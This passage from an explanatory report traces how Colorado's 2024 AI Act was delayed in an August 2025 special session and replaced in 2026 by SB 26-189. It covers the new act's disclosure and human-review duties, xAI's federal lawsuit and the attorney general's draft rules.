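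Lindstedt argued that the state needed time to get the rules right "so people don't lose their jobs". Titone thought companies had already had enough time. If they got more, she said, "they're going to try to repeal the law", as quoted in The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

### The $5 million estimate

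A federal tax law gave Polis another opportunity that summer. It reduced Colorado's revenue, and his budget office projected a deficit of $783 million. On August 6 he called legislators back for a special session starting August 21, through Executive Order D 2025 009, reprinted in the Colorado General Assembly's *Special Session Planning* (2025). Bills in a special session must relate to the subjects the governor names. Polis named the cost and implementation of the 2024 act, along with taxes, health care and food aid.

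He wrote that the act would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually" and would require extra money that fiscal year, because it was due to take effect in February. Even if his estimate was correct, $5 million was only about 0.6% of the deficit.

Polis did not break the figure down, and the legislature's analysts had no comparable figure in their estimates. They had budgeted no money for agencies in 2024 because the act did not clearly apply to any existing state computer system. In 2025 the legislature funded half a position in the Judicial Department, which had asked for seven to deal with software that scores the risk posed by people on probation. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that SB 25-318 would have saved the state about $72,000 in its first year. For a special-session bill to repeal the act and replace it with other protections, the same staff reduced the Judicial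 Department's appropriation by only $27,786.

Agencies might still have spent a lot. Software companies had added generative AI to products the state already used, and agencies disagreed about which of them the act covered. The analysts assumed that existing budgets were adequate and told agencies to request more money through the usual process if they needed it. But in the final fiscal note on *SB 25B-004* (2025), the bill that eventually passed, the analysts expected no savings from a delay. Polis could reasonably worry about future costs, but postponing the act would not help close the deficit.

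Rodriguez's proposed replacement would have made the deficit worse. JBC Staff (2025), the legislature's budget analysts, estimated that the proposal would cost $4.78 million in its first year and $7.14 million in its second. It covered more kinds of software than the 2024 act and would have applied to at least 19 state systems. Probation officers alone would have had to send disclosures to about 71,000 people a year.

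Local officials also worried about costs. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to stop the act from taking effect in February, citing millions of dollars in expenses and the risk of losing jobs, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025). Rodriguez had not wanted to discuss AI in the special session. He told Axios that doing so would be "distracting" and that his opponents wanted "to kill my policy".

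### The special session of August 2025

Legislators introduced four competing bills:

- SB 25B-004, by Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon, would have replaced the act with broader disclosure rules and made developers and deployers liable for violations.
- SB 25B-008, by Senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed the act and relied on discrimination law that applies to any technology.
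- HB 25B-1009, by Representative Ron Weinberg, would have limited the act to employment and public safety.
- HB 25B-1008 would have repealed most of the act and required only minimal disclosures.

Committees killed Baisley's and Weinberg's bills on the first day. They advanced the other two, and Rodriguez's bill passed 4 to 3 on a party-line vote, according to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

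More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios count quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. The lobbyists outnumbered the legislature's 100 members. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, attributed all 150 to the technology industry, but their clients also included health care companies.

Rodriguez's bill next had to pass the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Democrats had a 4–3 majority. He removed one Democrat, Jeff Bridges, and increased the party's majority to 5–2, a move The Colorado Sun called extraordinary. On August 24, the committee passed the bill 4 to 3, with Democrat Judy Amabile voting no. Under the old 4–3 split, one Democrat voting no would have been enough to defeat it.

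That night Democratic leaders told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. The Kiowa County Press reported that it would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez had already dropped a requirement to give people a list of 20 personal characteristics that influenced a decision, and had offered a three-month delay. He said businesses, schools, unions and consumer advocates supported the compromise. The largest technology companies complained that negotiators had left them out, according to KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks to Colorado's first-in-the-nation law regulating AI* (2025).

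By Monday morning the deal was collapsing over joint and several liability, a legal rule that lets an injured person collect all the damages from any one of the responsible parties, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards a job applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 80% responsible for the discrimination and the software vendor 20%. If each party owed only its own share, the vendor would pay $20,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the vendor, and if the employer had gone bankrupt, the vendor would probably never recover the other $80,000.

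Rodriguez's original bill protected developers in some cases, such as when they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse or had explicitly prohibited it. Simon writes that Rodriguez removed these protections during the Senate debate. Without them, a developer might have had to pay for a customer's misuse of its product even if it had forbidden that misuse.

The two sides explained the collapse differently. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short". Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce warned of serious harm to the state's business climate and criticized "pushing bad policy through a rushed special-session process", as quoted in The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Titone's explanation, in The Colorado Sun (2025), was that big technology companies "do not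 want any liability".

The companies had good reason to object to the version without protections, which Titone's explanation leaves out. But according to Simon, Rodriguez then offered to withdraw the liability amendment, and the deal still failed. That suggests the companies had other objections, or that neither side trusted the other enough to continue after that weekend.

The dispute also exposed a problem with the promise Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez made in June 2024 to shift some of the burden from companies that used AI products to the developers. Employers, schools and cities liked that idea. But the developers, which included some of the largest companies in the world, had no reason to accept it while they could still hope for a weaker law.

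On Monday afternoon Rodriguez gave up and replaced the text of his bill with a delay of the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone withdrew as a sponsor and urged colleagues to vote no. The House first voted for October 1 and then accepted June 30, Privacy World (2025) reported. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14. All three senators who voted no were Democrats, as were all but two of the House members who voted no.

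Bzdek called the technology industry the session's biggest winner. Simon considered the outcome a win for the act, because its requirements had survived and its supporters had already been willing to delay it by three months. He also predicted that the approaching deadline would make wholesale changes practically impossible, but that prediction proved wrong the following May.

Polis signed the delay on August 28. Legislators would return on January 14, 2026, for a 120-day regular session, which gave them until mid-May to agree on a new law before the old one took effect.

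## What replaced the law before the delayed date arrived?

Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, in 2026, seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and most of the paperwork. It keeps a person's right to know about an automated decision and, within limits, to contest it. Legislators passed it in 12 days because people outside the legislature had already spent five months negotiating the terms.

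### A working group without legislators

Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Working Group by letter on October 13, 2025. He told its members that "Colorado should not go it alone" and asked for policies in line with national standards. The 2024 task force had 26 members, including lobbyists and four legislators. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025) reported that the new group had 19 voting members, a professional facilitator and no legislators or lobbyists, and that only five people served on both. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) reported 18 members, drawn from AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups.

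The working group excluded lobbyists but included organizations that employ them. Its members included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and the Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed the 2025 bill. Others came from the ACLU of Colorado, the Community Economic Defense Project and the Garfield County school district. Adam Burrows, co-founder of the investment firm Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project served as go-betweens for the business and consumer groups. Burrows said that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours, according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

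On March 17, 2026, Polis announced a unanimous agreement. But Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly every member of the group had voted for the draft on condition of "targeted revisions", and that Burrows was one of the few to accept it as it stood. The group had repeatedly postponed its vote while members argued over questions such as whether to exempt hospitals and insurers.

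The August 2025 talks had collapsed over joint and several liability, so the group proposed that developers and deployers each be liable for their own share of the fault. The framework also dropped the risk programs and impact assessments, which had been much of the dispute. Consumer groups kept the notices, the right to correct data and a form of appeal.

Companies' complaints about the 2024 act had also become harder for legislators to ignore. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported that critics blamed the act for data analysis company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February.

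### Twelve days in May

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the bill on May 1. At its first hearing four days later, the ACLU and the Colorado Chamber testified in favor. Other witnesses wanted opposite changes, some to ease enforcement against developers and some to add protections for users, according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026).

Michelle Daily, a veterinarian and attorney, told the committee that she had applied for scientific-writing jobs at 60 and had received no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and too wide a range of degrees. She called the bill "not ideal" but thought its human review would have made a difference in her case.

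The working group's members pleaded with legislators to leave the main terms alone, and legislators largely did, though they cut the time companies would have to fix violations from the proposed 90 days to 60. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page records a Senate vote of 34 to 1 on May 7 and a House vote of 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, again by 34 to 1. State Representative Javier Mabrey voted yes "because some regulation is better than none", but said that Coloradans deserved much stronger protection.

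Polis signed the bill on May 14, the day after the session ended. He called it "a model for the rest of the country" and predicted that it would boost innovation and entrepreneurship, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). In 2024 he had argued that Congress should handle this subject, so recommending a state law for others to copy was a change for him.

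Rodriguez was less enthusiastic. He had told the Senate committee that he was "not happy with the end-all product", and at the signing he described the bill as one that "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with" (Wilson, 2026, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*). He told CBS News that his 2024 act "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

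### What the 2026 act requires

The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates automated decision-making technology, which means any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that people use to make or assist a decision about an individual. The category is broader than AI, although the act excludes calculators, databases and simple spreadsheets. The act does not use the terms "high-risk" or "algorithmic discrimination".

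The main duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Under the 2024 act, it was enough that the output could have altered the outcome. On its plainest reading, the new test requires that the output did alter it, which is much harder for an outsider to prove.

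The act covers seven areas instead of eight because legislators dropped legal services. It treats insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. It also exempts hospitals and other organizations subject to federal health privacy law from most duties, except when they make employment decisions.

A developer must tell deployers what its system is for, which uses it knows to be harmful, what categories of data it used for training and what limitations it knows of. It must also supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and notify deployers of material updates. It no longer has to explain how it tested the system for bias. Most of the remaining duties belong to the deployer:

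- Before using the technology in a decision, it must notify the person. A prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form, is enough.
- Within 30 days of a decision that goes against the person, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to learn more, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data it used.
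- On request, it must tell the person how to obtain personal data and correct factual errors. This right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
- On request, it must offer "meaningful human review" of the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The 2024 act excused a company from human review if it was not technically feasible or if an appeal was not in the person's best interest. The new act lets a company refuse because of the cost, but it is stricter about what counts as a review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

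The act leaves existing discrimination law in place and creates no new right to sue. In a discrimination case under state law, a court must divide fault between the AI system's developer and its deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids most contract clauses that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a large developer could require a small employer to cover the developer's share.

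Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and consumer-rights requirements. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before going to court. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the 60-day requirement expires on January 1, 2030. The legislature gave his office, which had worried in 2025 about policing so many deployers, only $46,190 and four-tenths of a position for the first year.

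### The rejected applicant under the new act

The woman whom the résumé-screening tool ranked 140th out of 200 could now get her advance notice through a link on the application page. The employer would have 30 days to describe the ranking's role in her rejection but would not have to give the principal reasons. The explanation therefore might not mention the four-year gap that the tool had wrongly found in her work history, and she might have to request her data to discover the error. She could correct the dates but not the ranking. If she asked for human review, the employer might reply that reviewing 170 unread applications was not commercially reasonable.

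Under the replacement law, the attorney general would have no mandatory impact assessment to demand. A vendor that learned its tool discriminated would still have to disclose this risk to the employers using it, but would no longer have to report it to the attorney general. If a person sued and won, the vendor would normally owe only its share of the damages, even if the employer had gone bankrupt.

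An employer that notified none of its 200 applicants would usually get 60 days to fix the problem before risking the maximum penalty of $4 million. The 2026 act has no small-business exemption, so a company with 30 employees would have the same duties as one with 400.

### The five promises of June 2024

The 2026 act does not completely fulfill any of the promises that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) made a month after the first signing.

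| Promise | Result | Deciding provision in the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition to the highest-risk systems | Partly met | The output must affect the outcome (section 1701), but the definition now extends beyond AI |
| Focus on developers, not smaller companies using their software | Not met | Deployers of every size owe the notices, explanations and reviews (sections 1704 and 1705) |
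| Replace proactive disclosure with investigation after the fact | Partly met | Public statements and reports to the attorney general are gone, but notice before use remains (section 1704) |
| Turn the appeal into a complaint to the attorney general | Not met | The person can still ask the deployer for human review (section 1705) |
| Welcome new technology, especially young companies, while preventing discrimination | Partly met | Companies can cure violations until 2030 (section 1706), but young ones get no special treatment and the duty to prevent discrimination is gone |

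The second result is the most debatable, because small companies that use AI also lost their most expensive duties. The fourth is a success for consumer groups because the three officials had offered to give up the direct appeal before negotiations began.

### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, three weeks before the new bill appeared, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, discriminating by content and viewpoint, and burdening users' speech. The company alleged that it would have to give up objective truth-seeking to promote Colorado's views on matters such as racial justice. It also claimed that the act was vague, denied equal protection and interfered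 with interstate commerce.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. This was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

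The act covered only unlawful disparities, but the department argued in its complaint that companies would feel pressure to eliminate all disparities, because they would have to act before any court had ruled on which ones were unlawful. This argument is stronger than the one in Trump's executive order, although the act required reasonable care, not equal results.

Weiser agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge ordered it on April 27. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it that session, so it also covers the 2026 act. Klamann reported in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* that the rewrite appeared to make the lawsuit moot, but the case was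 still open on November 16.

Once the attorney general adopts final rules, the order gives xAI 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The current pause on enforcement lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and the attorney general cannot later penalize violations committed during the pause. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general will be unable to penalize those that don't for some time after that.

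xAI has fewer grounds to challenge the new act, which imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and omits the diversity provision, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) noted. The compelled-speech claim could survive because developers must still document their systems. But the act excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids using it for them, so xAI may be able to keep Grok outside the law.

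### The attorney general's draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and lets him clarify what "materially influence" means. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft offered two competing tests for which tools the act covers, and the choice between them would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered.

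A revised draft followed on October 6. It presumes that a system materially influenced a decision about a person if the system's output concerned that person, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as a good tool. That is true, and the act requires an effect on the outcome. But the company, unlike the applicant, knows how it reached its decision, so it makes sense to ask the company for the evidence. Otherwise employers could escape the rules by saying that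 a human made the choice, as they had in New York City.

The draft would also give people the right to see their final score or rank and require deployers to name each source of personal data. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of data, to protect proprietary scoring models and prevent fraud. It also complained that the draft's rules on human review go beyond the act, which it said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That description omits the act's requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output.

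In July, before the first draft, the consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America (CFA), and Fairplay (2026) stressed that existing Colorado laws still bind developers and deployers. They also cited CFA's earlier call for federal regulators to clarify that companies need to look for less discriminatory algorithms. The 2026 act does not require companies to do this.

The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26, when the rules were still in draft. The law firm Davis Polk says in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) that the January start depends on the rules being completed, but the act contains no such condition.

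Polis leaves office on January 12, 2027, and Weiser and Rodriguez are also leaving because of term limits. The new governor can sign or veto further amendments, but enforcement will be up to Weiser's successor.
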